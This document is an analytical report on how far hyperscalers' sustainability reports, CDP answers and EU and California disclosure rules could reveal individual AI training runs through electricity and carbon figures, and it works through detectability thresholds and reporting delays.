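# What hyperscaler sustainability reports and EU data-center energy reporting reveal about individual workloads

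## How a training run appears in an annual electricity figure

Large cloud companies publish their electricity use once a year, usually in a sustainability report. The biggest, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, run worldwide fleets of very large data centers and are called hyperscalers. The European Union and some of its member states, including Germany and the Netherlands, also collect energy figures for individual data centers and publish part of what they collect. All these disclosures serve environmental accounting, and most cover a whole company or building without showing what the computers were doing. But a large AI training run, the job that produces a new AI model, now uses so much electricity that it might still be noticeable in these figures.

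Governments could use a training run's effect on electricity figures to help verify agreements to limit or declare large runs, since every run needs electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes energy monitoring among its twelve methods. If a known data center consumes more electricity than its reported activity suggests, it could be running unauthorized training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers monitoring power grids to find large, undeclared data centers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), this approach needs the cooperation of utilities, operators can generate power off the grid, and smelters, chip factories and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. Using figures that are already public avoids the need for utilities to cooperate.

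### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. Equipment that draws one megawatt (MW) of power for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. A thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the average American household's electricity use at about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so a continuous 100 MW would supply about 83,000 households.

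Annual disclosures mostly give energy, while announcements of new data centers mostly give power. The power figure is usually the maximum a site could draw, which is a poor guide to what it actually draws.

A data center also uses more electricity than its computers do, because fans, pumps and chillers use power to remove heat, and some energy is lost in every conversion between the grid and the server. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the data center's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses over the same period. ISO (2026) published the second edition of the international standard for PUE, the current one, in January 2026. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At a PUE of 1.2, a facility whose computers draw 100 MW draws 120 MW in total. Overhead makes up 1 − 1/PUE of the facility's energy, which is 9.1% at a PUE of 1.1 and 16.7% at 1.2 (Mughees,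 Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*).

An annual total normally covers the whole facility, including cooling. An estimate of a run that starts from the chips' electricity use therefore has to add the other server hardware and then multiply by the PUE to be comparable with a published total. The run sizes used here already include both adjustments.

### What a training run draws

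A training run is one continuous job that trains an AI model on many chips, usually for weeks or months. Each chip processes its own slice of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips then exchange results so that they all continue from the same version, and the cycle repeats. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the electrical load of training runs, describes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working in lockstep. When a cycle ends, every few seconds, a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95% within a fraction of a second.

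Over an hour those dips average out. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) describes training demand as flat by the hour and by the day, with servers drawing on average 70 to 80% of their rated maximum throughout the run. Training demand doesn't vary with users' habits, whereas the load from inference, the work of answering users' requests with a finished model, follows a daily and weekly rhythm. Mughees and colleagues liken training, at hourly resolution, to a large and fairly firm industrial load.

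The server that Newkirk and colleagues model holds eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and draws 7.3 kilowatts on average. At that rate, 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers draw about 91 MW, or 100 MW at the facility's meter if the PUE is 1.1. Newkirk and colleagues give a site of this size a design load of roughly 131 MW, because its power supply has to handle peak demand and hot weather. Multiplying the design load by the length of the run therefore overstates the energy used by almost a third.

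An annual electricity total combines training with all of a company's other computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated in 2025 that AI power demand divides about equally between training, experiments and inference. Ostrovsky shows that the run that produces the released model accounts for less than a quarter of research computing spending at each of three companies, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments, dead ends and unreleased models take up much of the rest. Hyperscalers' totals also include their older cloud business. *EasyRider* describes an ordinary cloud data center as handling tens or hundreds of millions of different jobs, each a tiny load, whose combined demand changes slowly over minutes or hours.

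### The averaging arithmetic

Two lines of arithmetic take a run from the meter to the annual figure:

energy of the run = facility-level power × duration

equivalent constant load = energy of the run ÷ 8,760 hours

The divisor is the number of hours in a year. Two invented runs serve as yardsticks from here on.

| | Smaller example run | Larger example run |
|---|---|---|
| Facility-level power | 100 MW | 500 MW |
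| Duration | 90 days (2,160 hours) | 120 days (2,880 hours) |
| Energy | 216 GWh | 1,440 GWh |
| Equivalent constant load over a year | 24.7 MW | 164 MW |

In an annual total, the smaller example run looks the same as a facility that drew 24.7 MW all year or a 300 MW run that lasted 30 days. The total combines power and duration, so nobody can work out either one without outside knowledge of the other.

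Real training runs have reached the smaller size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the most computing-intensive models in its data, such as Grok 3 and Llama 4 Behemoth, at more than 100 MW during training, though it has no power figures for many of the newest models. According to Epoch AI, the power needed for the largest runs has grown 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, 100 MW would become 500 MW in about two years. Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, used 310 GWh, which already falls between the two yardsticks.

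A training run can span two reporting years. Suppose the smaller example run starts on 1 November and the company reports by calendar year. Sixty-one of its 90 days fall in the first year and 29 in the second, so 146.4 GWh goes into one total and 69.6 GWh into the next. Averaged over a full year, these amounts equal constant loads of 16.7 MW and 7.9 MW. The larger example run, with the same starting date, divides almost evenly, into 732 GWh and 708 GWh. Each part then has to be distinguished from all the other electricity use in its year. A reader who suspected that a run crossed the boundary could add the two years together, but the sum would also include two years of other workloads.

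Developers can also split one run across several locations. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across multiple data center campuses. If the smaller example run were split equally among four sites, each site's annual figure would include 54 GWh from it. A company-wide total would include all four shares but would not separate them from the rest of the fleet's electricity use.

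### When a run is large enough to show

In every kind of disclosure, a training run is detectable only if its energy use exceeds the uncertainty about what the total would have been without it.

The uncertainty is how far off an outsider's prediction of the total could be, which has little to do with the accuracy of meters. Even if a company measures and publishes its consumption exactly, outsiders can't detect a training run in the figure unless they had a good idea what number to expect. If a hypothetical company used 20 TWh in a year, and a well-informed outsider who knew nothing of any training run could have predicted that total to within 5%, the uncertainty is 1,000 GWh. The larger example run exceeds this, but the smaller one, at 216 GWh, is too small to detect. For a single site that uses 1,000 GWh a year and is predictable to within 10%, the uncertainty is 100 GWh, and the smaller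 run is more than twice that. The site prediction is less accurate in percentage terms but more useful, because the site's total is so much smaller.

Several things make totals hard to predict. Weather is a minor one. If a site's computers use 900 GWh and a hot year raises its PUE from 1.10 to 1.12, the site's total rises by 18 GWh with no change in computing. A company's total can also change when it buys or sells facilities, or changes which ones it counts.

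Growth is a far larger problem, especially at the sites where the biggest runs happen. Epoch AI's table of the largest AI data centers lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, with no computing capacity in May 2025 and the equivalent of about 470,000 H100 chips in December. Last year's consumption barely helps predict this year's at such a site. Its annual figure would rise steeply with or without a training run, because new machines had come online.

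The test is also lenient, since it counts the run's entire energy as extra. Without the run, the chips would probably have trained another model, run experiments or served users, and the year's total would have been much the same. Even idle hardware uses 20 to 25% of its full-load power, according to Mughees and colleagues. So a run that fails the test can't be detected in the annual figure, and even one that passes may not be detectable if it only replaced other work on the same chips.

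### Separate questions, and the resolution each one needs

Identifying a training run from an electricity figure means establishing that a large electrical load existed, where and when it ran, whose it was, and whether it was training. These questions need different evidence, and a disclosure may answer one without helping with the rest.

How much an electricity figure can reveal about a training run depends on its resolution, meaning how finely it divides electricity use by time, place and purpose. A single worldwide total for a year has the lowest resolution on all three. At best, an unexplained jump in that total shows that a large load appeared somewhere in the fleet during the year. A table of sites improves the resolution by place but not by time. Monthly figures for the same sites would also narrow the date and make a large run easier to notice. The smaller example run adds 72 GWh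 to a 30-day month if it lasts the whole month, which would be hard to overlook at the invented site above, where an average month comes to about 83 GWh.

Even when the location of a training run is known, the company that reports the electricity may not be the company that trained the model. Epoch AI's table lists Microsoft as the owner of the Fairwater site in Atlanta, and OpenAI and Microsoft as its users. Colossus 2 in Tennessee belongs to SpaceXAI, and its users are SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic. An exact annual figure for either site would still not show which user caused an increase.

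Whether a load was training is the hardest thing to establish from an annual total, because a megawatt-hour of training counts the same as one of inference or of experiments that never led to a model. Training draws power in a lockstep rhythm, which a year's average erases but sufficiently frequent measurements preserve. In tests on simulated power data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, using facility-level readings taken at least twice a second. Two readings a second come to about 63 million a year, compared with one in an annual disclosure. Unless the company breaks down the total by purpose, attributing an increase to training requires other evidence, such as a model's release date or a public statement about where the company trained it.

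### Counting the delay

Delay here means the time from the end of a run to the publication of the first figure that includes it. It consists of the wait until the reporting year closes, which varies by run, and the subsequent wait for publication, which is the same for every run.

With a fixed publication date, the delay before a training run's electricity appears in a public figure depends on when in the year the run ends. A company might report by calendar year and publish each year's figures on 1 July of the following year. If the smaller example run lasts from 1 January to 31 March 2025, its electricity first appears in a public figure on 1 July 2026, 15 months after the run ends. If the same run lasts from 3 October to 31 December 2025, its electricity appears in the same document, six months after the run ends.

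A run that crosses the year's end can have an even shorter delay between finishing and first appearing in the figures. If it starts on 1 November 2025 and ends on 29 January 2026, the July 2026 figures include its first 61 days, five months after it finished. The remaining 29 days are not included until July 2027. The shorter delay helps only if the first 61 days use enough electricity to pass the visibility test on their own.

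Such delays are long for this industry. The power capacity of the largest single data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, that capacity would nearly triple between the day the January run ended and the day its electricity use became public.

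## Annual company-wide totals, CDP answers and climate-disclosure laws

Company-wide totals are the least detailed public electricity figures but the easiest to find. Microsoft, Google and Meta each publish one every year. Amazon publishes ratios and carbon figures instead, so outsiders can do little more than guess its electricity use.

### Three totals and their growth

Microsoft's *Data Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the company used 37.03 TWh of electricity in its 2025 fiscal year, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025. That is 7.20 TWh, or 24%, more than the 29.83 TWh it used the year before. Its electricity use has more than tripled since the 2020 fiscal year.

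Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) covers calendar year 2025. New Project Media, a market-intelligence firm, reports in *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) that Google used 43.6 TWh in total, of which its data centers used more than 42 TWh. Press accounts give two different growth rates, which can both be right. The New Project Media article says data-center use rose 39%, or 11.8 TWh, from 2024, although its headline applies the 39% to the whole company. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports a 37% rise in electricity demand. If nearly all the growth came from data centers, 11.8 TWh is about 39% of the data centers' 2024 use and about 37% of the whole company's.

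Meta is the smallest of the three. Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) gives 18.42 TWh for 2024, up 20% from 15.33 TWh in 2023.

Some published totals cover all energy rather than just electricity. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* for Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists 44.05 TWh of "total energy consumption" for 2025, which includes fuels and purchased heating and cooling. This total exceeds the electricity figure by about 0.45 TWh, and that difference is twice the energy of the smaller example run. Microsoft's energy and electricity totals differ by almost the same amount.

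The two example runs, at 216 GWh and 1,440 GWh, compare with the three totals as follows.

| | Microsoft, year to June 2025 | Google, 2025 | Meta, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 37.03 TWh | 43.6 TWh | 18.42 TWh |
| Growth over the previous year | 7.20 TWh | 11.8 TWh | 3.10 TWh |
| Smaller run as a share of the total | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Smaller run as a share of the growth | 3% | 2% | 7% |
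| Larger run as a share of the total | 3.9% | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| Larger run as a share of the growth | 20% | 12% | 46% |

An outsider could use a company's annual growth to spot the larger run only if they knew roughly how much growth to expect. This is true even at Meta, where the run would make up almost half of a year's growth, as the last row shows.

### How well outsiders could have predicted the totals

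A simple test is to forecast each total by assuming that the company's electricity use grows by the same percentage as it did the year before. The table below does this with the companies' current figures for past years. For Google, it uses the 27% growth that Axios reported for 2024.

| | Forecast | Reported total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fiscal 2023 | 24.19 TWh | 23.57 TWh | −0.63 TWh |
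| Microsoft, fiscal 2024 | 30.60 TWh | 29.83 TWh | −0.77 TWh |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 37.76 TWh | 37.03 TWh | −0.73 TWh |
| Meta, 2022 | 12.38 TWh | 11.51 TWh | −0.87 TWh |
| Meta, 2023 | 14.06 TWh | 15.33 TWh | +1.27 TWh |
| Meta, 2024 | 20.41 TWh | 18.42 TWh | −1.99 TWh |
| Google, 2025 | about 40.4 TWh | 43.6 TWh | about +3.2 TWh |

Even the most accurate of these forecasts was off by almost three times the energy the smaller run used, so a run of that size could not be detected in any of the totals.

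The larger run uses 1.44 TWh, which is less than the forecast error for Google in 2025 or Meta in 2024 but about twice the error for Microsoft in each of its three years. Microsoft's total has grown more steadily than the others, so a sudden extra 1.44 TWh might look odd.

That steadiness depends on the forecasting rule, though. An outsider who expected Microsoft to add as many terawatt-hours as the year before, rather than grow by the same percentage, would have forecast 36.09 TWh for fiscal 2025, which is 0.93 TWh too low. The two rules are equally reasonable, but their forecasts differ by 1.66 TWh, which is more than the larger run's electricity use. An outsider could also have forecast from revenue. Microsoft used about 122 MWh per million dollars of revenue in fiscal 2024, and the same ratio a year later would have meant 34.28 TWh, which is 2.74 TWh below the real total.

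Better information about construction would help, but it is hard for outsiders to know when new capacity starts operating. Amazon reports that it added more than 1.2 gigawatts of data-center capacity in the last quarter of 2025. At full power, 1.2 gigawatts of capacity uses about 0.88 TWh in a month. If it starts operating a month earlier or later than outsiders assumed, the annual total can change by up to four times the energy of the smaller run.

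If Microsoft's annual energy use exceeded every forecast by 1.4 TWh, the cause might be a popular chatbot or a few large data centers that opened early.

### What Amazon publishes instead

Amazon's sustainability report for 2025 is 51 pages long, while Google's is 117. Axios' *Amazon's AI expansion drives emissions to record high* (2026) notes that Amazon's report generally contains less discussion of its environmental metrics. Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Reporting Framework Summary*, an index to the report, directs readers who want "energy consumption" to the climate chapter and a page of data tables. That page lists Amazon's carbon emissions by category and the capacity of its renewable energy projects by country, but not how much electricity the company consumed.

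This gap matters for training runs because, according to Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI run their most demanding AI work on its infrastructure.

Amazon publishes much of its electricity data as ratios. Its data centers had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2025, and it matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for Amazon explains that the company calculates this percentage by adding the output of its renewable energy projects to the renewable share of the grid power it uses, then dividing by its total consumption. Amazon has therefore worked out its total, but the review covers only the percentage, and readers can't calculate the total from that.

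Amazon's *2025 AWS Summary*, which covers its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also mentions 131 TWh a year of carbon-free energy production. This figure is for supply, probably future supply. Amazon's portfolio of about 42 gigawatts includes projects still under construction, and would produce 131 TWh a year if all of it ran at an average of 36% of capacity, which is plausible for a mix of wind, solar and nuclear power.

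The best clue is water. The AWS summary gives both the amount of water that its data centers withdrew in 2025, 9.4 billion liters, and the amount per kilowatt-hour of computing load, 0.12 liters. Dividing one by the other gives an estimate of the electricity that the computing equipment used:

9.4 billion liters ÷ 0.12 liters per kWh ≈ 78 billion kWh, or 78 TWh

Multiplying the computing load by the PUE of 1.14 gives about 89 TWh for the whole facilities, roughly twice what Google's data centers used. The estimate is rough because the two water figures may not cover the same buildings. Rounding alone puts the computing load anywhere between 75 and 82 TWh, since the true ratio could be anything from 0.115 to 0.125 liters and the water total is also rounded. That 7 TWh range is about five times the energy used by the larger example run.

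Reporters have not obtained much more detail. Amazon declined to disclose the exact mix of power sources for its data centers, according to Semafor's *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*.

### Whose total a run goes into

Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon follow an accounting rule called operational control, under which a company counts the energy used at the facilities it runs, regardless of who owns them or uses their output. Amazon defines control as the authority to introduce and carry out operating policies at a site.

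This rule assigns the electricity used in a training run to whoever operates the data center. When Anthropic trains a model on servers it rents from Amazon, the electricity belongs in Amazon's accounts. The same applies to Microsoft when OpenAI trains a model in a data center that Microsoft operates. A developer that kept its own accounts would record this electricity as an indirect effect of a service it bought, normally in tons of carbon rather than megawatt-hours.

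Hyperscalers also rent data-center space from other operators, and the energy used there counts toward the tenant's total if the tenant controls the equipment. Microsoft and Amazon both include leased data centers in their figures. Meta's leased data centers used 3.07 TWh in 2024, nearly three times as much as in 2022 and 17% of the company's total. That total includes the energy used to train any model Meta trained there.

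Landlords usually run the cooling and other overhead in rented buildings, and companies account for it differently. In 2023 Meta moved the emissions from this overhead into the category for its own purchased electricity. Google treats them as indirect emissions from leased assets, according to Ernst & Young, and counts only its own computing equipment at those sites as purchased electricity. Its electricity total probably leaves out the overhead too. If the smaller example run took place in a rented building with a PUE of 1.2, all 216 GWh would count under Meta's method, but only 180 GWh under Google's.

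A hyperscaler's total can also leave out a run entirely. If the hyperscaler buys computing as a finished service from a specialist AI cloud company that operates its own servers, such as CoreWeave, the specialist controls the equipment and normally counts the electricity in its own accounts. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the total whether a hyperscaler is renting more of its computing this way or has slowed down.

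Through 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) published no annual electricity totals. For OpenAI and Anthropic, a total based on operational control would have been of limited use because they rented most of their computing, so it would have excluded their largest runs. An annual total from xAI would have revealed more about individual runs than one from any hyperscaler, because xAI built and operated its own data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, mainly to train and serve its own models, and had little other computing that could obscure a large run.

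### The missing line for AI

Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon don't publish a separate electricity figure for AI, let alone one for training. Google's 42 TWh total for data centers combines AI training with web search, video, email and the computing it sells to other companies.

Data-center operators' environmental reports do not distinguish AI from other workloads. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers and what this could mean for artificial intelligence* (2025), Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, considered whether the general figures in these reports could serve as an approximation for AI. The figures were often insufficient even for assessing a company's data centers as a whole. The resulting estimate of AI's worldwide carbon emissions in 2025 ranges from 32.6 to 79.7 million tons.

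In an earlier commentary in *Joule* (2025), de Vries-Gao worked from the supply of AI chips instead of company reports, estimating how many chips the industry could have made and how much power they would draw. The estimate for AI hardware produced in 2023 and 2024 was between 46 and 82 TWh of electricity a year. The difference between those two figures is enough for 25 runs of the larger size. Estimates like this are useful for judging the growth of the whole industry, but they cannot show what one company did in one year.

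Cloud companies have more detailed data. Amazon offers its cloud customers a tool that estimates the carbon emissions of their own computing, broken down by region, service and account. A developer that trained a model on Amazon's servers could use it to see something close to a carbon footprint for the training. Only the customer gets these figures, so the public would see them only if the customer published them.

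### Estimates, reviews and revised years

Some of the electricity in these totals is estimated rather than metered. Google uses utility bills, invoices and meter readings where it has them, and otherwise estimates consumption from floor area. Microsoft fills gaps in its emissions data using either floor area or capacity in megawatts, depending on the type of building. Where Amazon cannot get a data center's actual consumption, it extrapolates from similar operations and adjusts for equipment efficiency.

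These methods are reasonable for carbon accounting, where errors at individual buildings tend to cancel out, but they can hide a training run. If a company estimates a building's electricity from its capacity, the result is the same whether the servers spent the year training a model at full power or sat half idle, so a run in that building would not change the total. The companies do not publish how much of their data-center electricity they estimate this way, though large new sites that they operate themselves are the most likely to be metered.

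All four companies hire accountants to check some of their environmental figures. Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's, and Ernst & Young reviewed the others'. The checks provide limited assurance, which means the accountants mostly question staff, study how the company collects its data and look for numbers that seem out of line. Ernst & Young says such a check provides substantially less assurance than a full examination. It concluded that it knew of no material changes that Alphabet's figures needed.

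Ernst & Young's letter gives no threshold for what counts as "material", but 5% is a common rule of thumb in checks of carbon accounts. Five percent of Alphabet's total energy use is 2.2 TWh, so an error bigger than the larger example run might not change the firm's conclusion. The accountants also have no reason to ask what the servers were doing.

Deloitte's review is also limited to Microsoft's 2025 fiscal year and excludes the earlier years shown beside it in the tables. Calculating growth to 2025 from the current fact sheet therefore takes two numbers, and the review covers only one of them.

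Companies can also change the earlier number after publishing it. Microsoft recalculates past years when it buys or sells a business, adopts a new method or finds significant errors. It counts an acquired company from the year after the purchase, and its latest data include the game publisher Activision Blizzard King, which it bought in October 2023. Meta lists method changes for every year from 2021 to 2024.

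Revisions to past figures can change year-to-year comparisons, so a search for an unexplained jump should use figures for both years from the same edition of a report. Energy Connects' *Amazon’s Emissions Climbed 6% in 2024 on Data Center Buildout* (2025) gives Amazon's original carbon figure for 2024 as 68.25 million tons. A year later, after updating its method, Amazon raised that figure by 1.9%, to 69.55 million tons. Emissions in 2025 were 16% higher than the revised figure but 18% higher than the original one. A 1.9% revision to Microsoft's electricity use for fiscal 2024 would be about 570 GWh, more than two and a half times the energy of the smaller run.

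### Regional figures and CDP

Microsoft also publishes its electricity use by region, in a part of the fact sheet that Deloitte did not review. In its reviewed figures, Alphabet breaks down its emissions by region but not its energy use.

The regions are too large to help much. Both companies divide their emissions tables into just four: North America; Latin America; Asia or Asia Pacific; and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. When emissions from purchased electricity are calculated from the average carbon intensity of local grids, North America accounts for 52% of Microsoft's and 77% of Alphabet's. If electricity use divides in about the same way, Microsoft used around 19 TWh there and Google more than 30 TWh. The smaller run would be about 1% of Microsoft's North American figure. It would be far easier to spot in Latin America, where both companies have much less computing, but for the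 same reason they are unlikely to train a very large model there.

CDP is a non-profit that runs a yearly environmental questionnaire for companies, mainly on behalf of investors and large customers. It asks for energy use in megawatt-hours, divided into fuels and purchased electricity and into renewable and non-renewable sources. It also asks for electricity consumption by country, which is more useful than a company-wide total, but it does not ask what the electricity was used for.

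A country figure is most revealing where a company has only a few data centers. If a hyperscaler uses 2 TWh a year in a country and outsiders can predict that to within 10%, the uncertainty is 200 GWh, slightly less than the smaller run would use. A hyperscaler's US figure is so large that it adds little information to the North American figure, and many of the largest AI data centers are in the United States.

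Answering CDP is voluntary, and companies can choose whether to publish their answers. Google and Microsoft have both posted theirs on their websites in past years. The extra detail in these answers is checked less than the headline figures. Ernst & Young states that it did not review anything in Alphabet's CDP submission beyond the metrics in its own letter, and those metrics include no energy figures by country.

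CDP answers, including the country breakdown, also tend to come out several months after the companies' own reports for the same year. The questionnaire usually closes in September or October, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft published their 2026 reports in June and July.

### California's SB 253 and the EU's reporting rules

All the disclosures so far are voluntary. Two sets of laws could require disclosure from developers that have chosen not to publish.

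California's SB 253, a 2023 law, applies to US companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. It covers private companies as well as listed ones, so staying private does not exempt a large AI developer. From 2026, these companies must publish the emissions from the fuel they burn and the energy they buy. From 2027, they must add indirect emissions from their suppliers and customers.

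The law requires companies to report company-wide emissions but not electricity use. For a hyperscaler that already publishes an annual report, this adds no finer detail. For a developer that rents its computing, the figures due in 2026 would mostly cover its offices, because emissions from rented servers count as indirect. The developer would first report those emissions in 2027, in a total that also includes emissions from everything else it buys.

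A developer that generates its own power would reveal more. xAI installed gas turbines at its Memphis site, and their emissions count as the company's direct emissions, which are among the emissions due to be reported in 2026. But xAI is now part of SpaceX, and the law allows a parent company to report for its whole group, so a single figure could combine emissions from the turbines and rocket launches.

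The California Air Resources Board, which administers the law, set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline. For that first round, a developer or other company that had not been collecting emissions data when the board issued an enforcement notice in December 2024 could submit a statement saying so instead of figures.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive comes closer to what an outsider would need, because companies reporting under its standards are asked for their total energy consumption in megawatt-hours, broken down into fossil, nuclear and renewable sources. But as in the voluntary reports, these figures cover the whole company over a year and do not separate AI from other uses.

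In early 2026 the EU adopted changes that limit the directive to fewer companies than first planned. It now applies to European companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Groups based outside Europe must report if they earn more than €450 million a year in the EU, starting with the 2028 financial year, with the first reports due in 2029. An American developer with enough European customers could then have to publish sustainability information for the first time. If it still rented its servers, its own energy figure would leave out its training runs, as under California's law.

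### How late each figure arrives

The table shows the shortest and longest delays for runs that finished during each reporting period.

| Disclosure | Period covered | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's electricity total | January to December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 6 to 18 months |
| Amazon's report, without an electricity total | January to December 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 6 to 18 months |
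| First emissions figures under SB 253, for a company that reports by calendar year | January to December 2025 | due by 10 August 2026 | 7 to 19 months |
| Meta's electricity total | January to December 2024 | around September 2025 | 8 to 20 months |
| Microsoft's electricity total | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2026 | 12 to 24 months |

Ernst & Young signed its review of Alphabet's figures on 22 June 2026 and Google published them eight days later, so little of Google's delay comes after the review. Amazon published nearly six weeks after the date of the review of its renewable energy percentage.

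Microsoft is the slowest, publishing a full year after its fiscal year closed. If a run ended on 31 December 2025 in a Google data center, its electricity was in a public total six months later. The same run in a Microsoft data center would fall in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. If Microsoft keeps to its current timetable, it will publish that year's total in July 2027, about 18 months after the run finished.

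## What market-based and location-based carbon figures show about electricity use

Amazon publishes its carbon emissions but not its electricity use, and California's SB 253 requires companies to report only emissions. Companies calculate the emissions from purchased electricity by multiplying the megawatt-hours they bought by a rate of carbon per megawatt-hour. An outsider who knows the rate can divide the emissions by it to find the electricity use. This works with location-based figures but not with market-based ones.

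### The two methods

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a set of carbon accounting standards. Under the protocol, Scope 2 covers emissions from purchased electricity, heat and cooling. Scope 1 covers emissions from fuel that a company burns itself, and Scope 3 covers the emissions of its suppliers and customers.

The GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance requires companies to calculate their Scope 2 emissions using two methods, according to its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where a company operates. The market-based method reflects the electricity the company chooses to buy.

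location-based emissions = electricity used on each grid × average carbon intensity of that grid, added up over all grids

market-based emissions = electricity covered by contracts × carbon intensity of the contracted sources + remaining electricity × a default rate

The emissions rate for contracted wind or solar power is zero. The default rate should ideally come from the "residual mix", the electricity left on the grid after other buyers have claimed their clean power. Where nobody publishes a residual mix, companies can currently use the grid average.

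Companies usually use energy attribute certificates to support their claims of using clean electricity. A registry issues a wind or solar farm one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and whoever retires the certificate may count a megawatt-hour of their own consumption as clean. These certificates are called renewable energy certificates in the United States and guarantees of origin in Europe. The electricity goes into the grid and mixes with power from other sources. Certificates sold separately from the power are called "unbundled".

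In a power purchase agreement, the buyer agrees, often before construction, to pay for a project's output for many years, which helps the developer borrow. In a physical agreement, the buyer takes the power. In a virtual one, the project sells its power on the local market, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. The buyer in a virtual agreement normally keeps the certificates.

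The current rules on matching purchases to consumption are loose. In an example from GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, a building in California can cover its nighttime electricity use with certificates from daytime generation in Texas.

Market-based figures are uninformative unless a company has no contracts at all. Deloitte's *Process for Calculating GHG Emissions* notes that a company uses location-based data where market-based data are unavailable, which makes the two figures for those operations the same.

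### Meta's data center in Altoona

Meta's site in Altoona, Iowa, used 1,585,392 MWh in 2024. Meta reports location-based Scope 2 emissions of 666,434 metric tons for the site and market-based emissions of zero. Dividing emissions by electricity gives the carbon intensity that Meta applied:

666,434 tons ÷ 1,585,392 MWh = 0.42 tons per MWh

Anyone who knew this rate could have calculated Meta's electricity use from its location-based emissions alone, but not from its market-based figure of zero. If Meta had trained a model there that used 216 GWh, as much as the smaller example run, its location-based emissions would have risen by about 91,000 tons. Its market-based emissions would have stayed at zero as long as Meta bought another 216 GWh of clean power.

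Meta does publish electricity use for Altoona and its other data centers, so Altoona can serve as a test. The table assumes that an outsider knows each year's emissions but only the previous year's carbon intensity.

| Altoona | Actual electricity | Recovered from emissions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 950.7 GWh | 751.1 GWh | −199.6 GWh (−21%) |
| 2022 | 1,043.6 GWh | 1,061.2 GWh | +17.6 GWh (+2%) |
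| 2023 | 1,243.3 GWh | 1,169.6 GWh | −73.7 GWh (−6%) |
| 2024 | 1,585.4 GWh | 1,557.0 GWh | −28.4 GWh (−2%) |

In 2022 and 2024, the error is small compared with the smaller run's 216 GWh. In 2021, it is almost as large as the run's electricity use, because the carbon intensity in Meta's figures dropped from 0.57 to 0.45 tons per MWh in one year. Using an older rate can produce a larger error. For example, dividing the 2024 emissions by the 2020 rate gives 1,177 GWh, which is 409 GWh too low.

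Working out electricity use from a carbon figure requires the emission rate the company used, even if better data exist. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists the sources of its rates, and most are older than the year they are applied to. For the year to June 2025, Microsoft applied 2023 rates to its US electricity and 2022 rates to most countries outside a short list. An outsider who used the grid's actual emission rate during a training run would therefore get the wrong figure for electricity use.

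With the right grid emission rate, location-based emissions can be converted almost exactly into electricity use. Meta's site in Sarpy, Nebraska, had the same carbon intensity in 2024 as its Altoona site, presumably because both are in the same grid region. Converting Altoona's emissions with Sarpy's ratio gives Altoona's actual electricity use to within about 2 MWh. Since rates like these are public, a company that published location-based emissions for a single site would in effect be publishing that site's electricity use. To work out how much a single run used, an outsider would still need a good estimate of what the site would have used without it.

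### Recovering a whole company's electricity

Company-wide emissions are harder to convert to electricity use because they combine many grids in proportions that change each year. Microsoft publishes both emissions and electricity by region, so the same test works on its regional figures. This table applies the ratios of electricity to emissions from fiscal year 2024 to the location-based emissions for 2025.

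| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | Actual electricity | Recovered from emissions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.90 TWh | 20.28 TWh | −0.62 TWh (−3.0%) |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 9.98 TWh | 9.33 TWh | −0.65 TWh (−6.5%) |
| Asia | 5.49 TWh | 5.46 TWh | −0.03 TWh (−0.6%) |
| Latin America | 0.66 TWh | 0.80 TWh | +0.14 TWh (+20%) |
| Whole company | 37.03 TWh | 36.05 TWh | −0.98 TWh (−2.6%) |

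The 2.6% error amounts to 0.98 TWh, which is four and a half times the energy of the smaller run and about two-thirds that of the larger one. It is also larger than the 0.73 TWh error of the simple growth forecast for the same year, which used no emissions data.

Estimating Microsoft's North American electricity use from the region's share of its emissions gives only about 19 TWh, because the company's electricity there is cleaner than its company-wide average.

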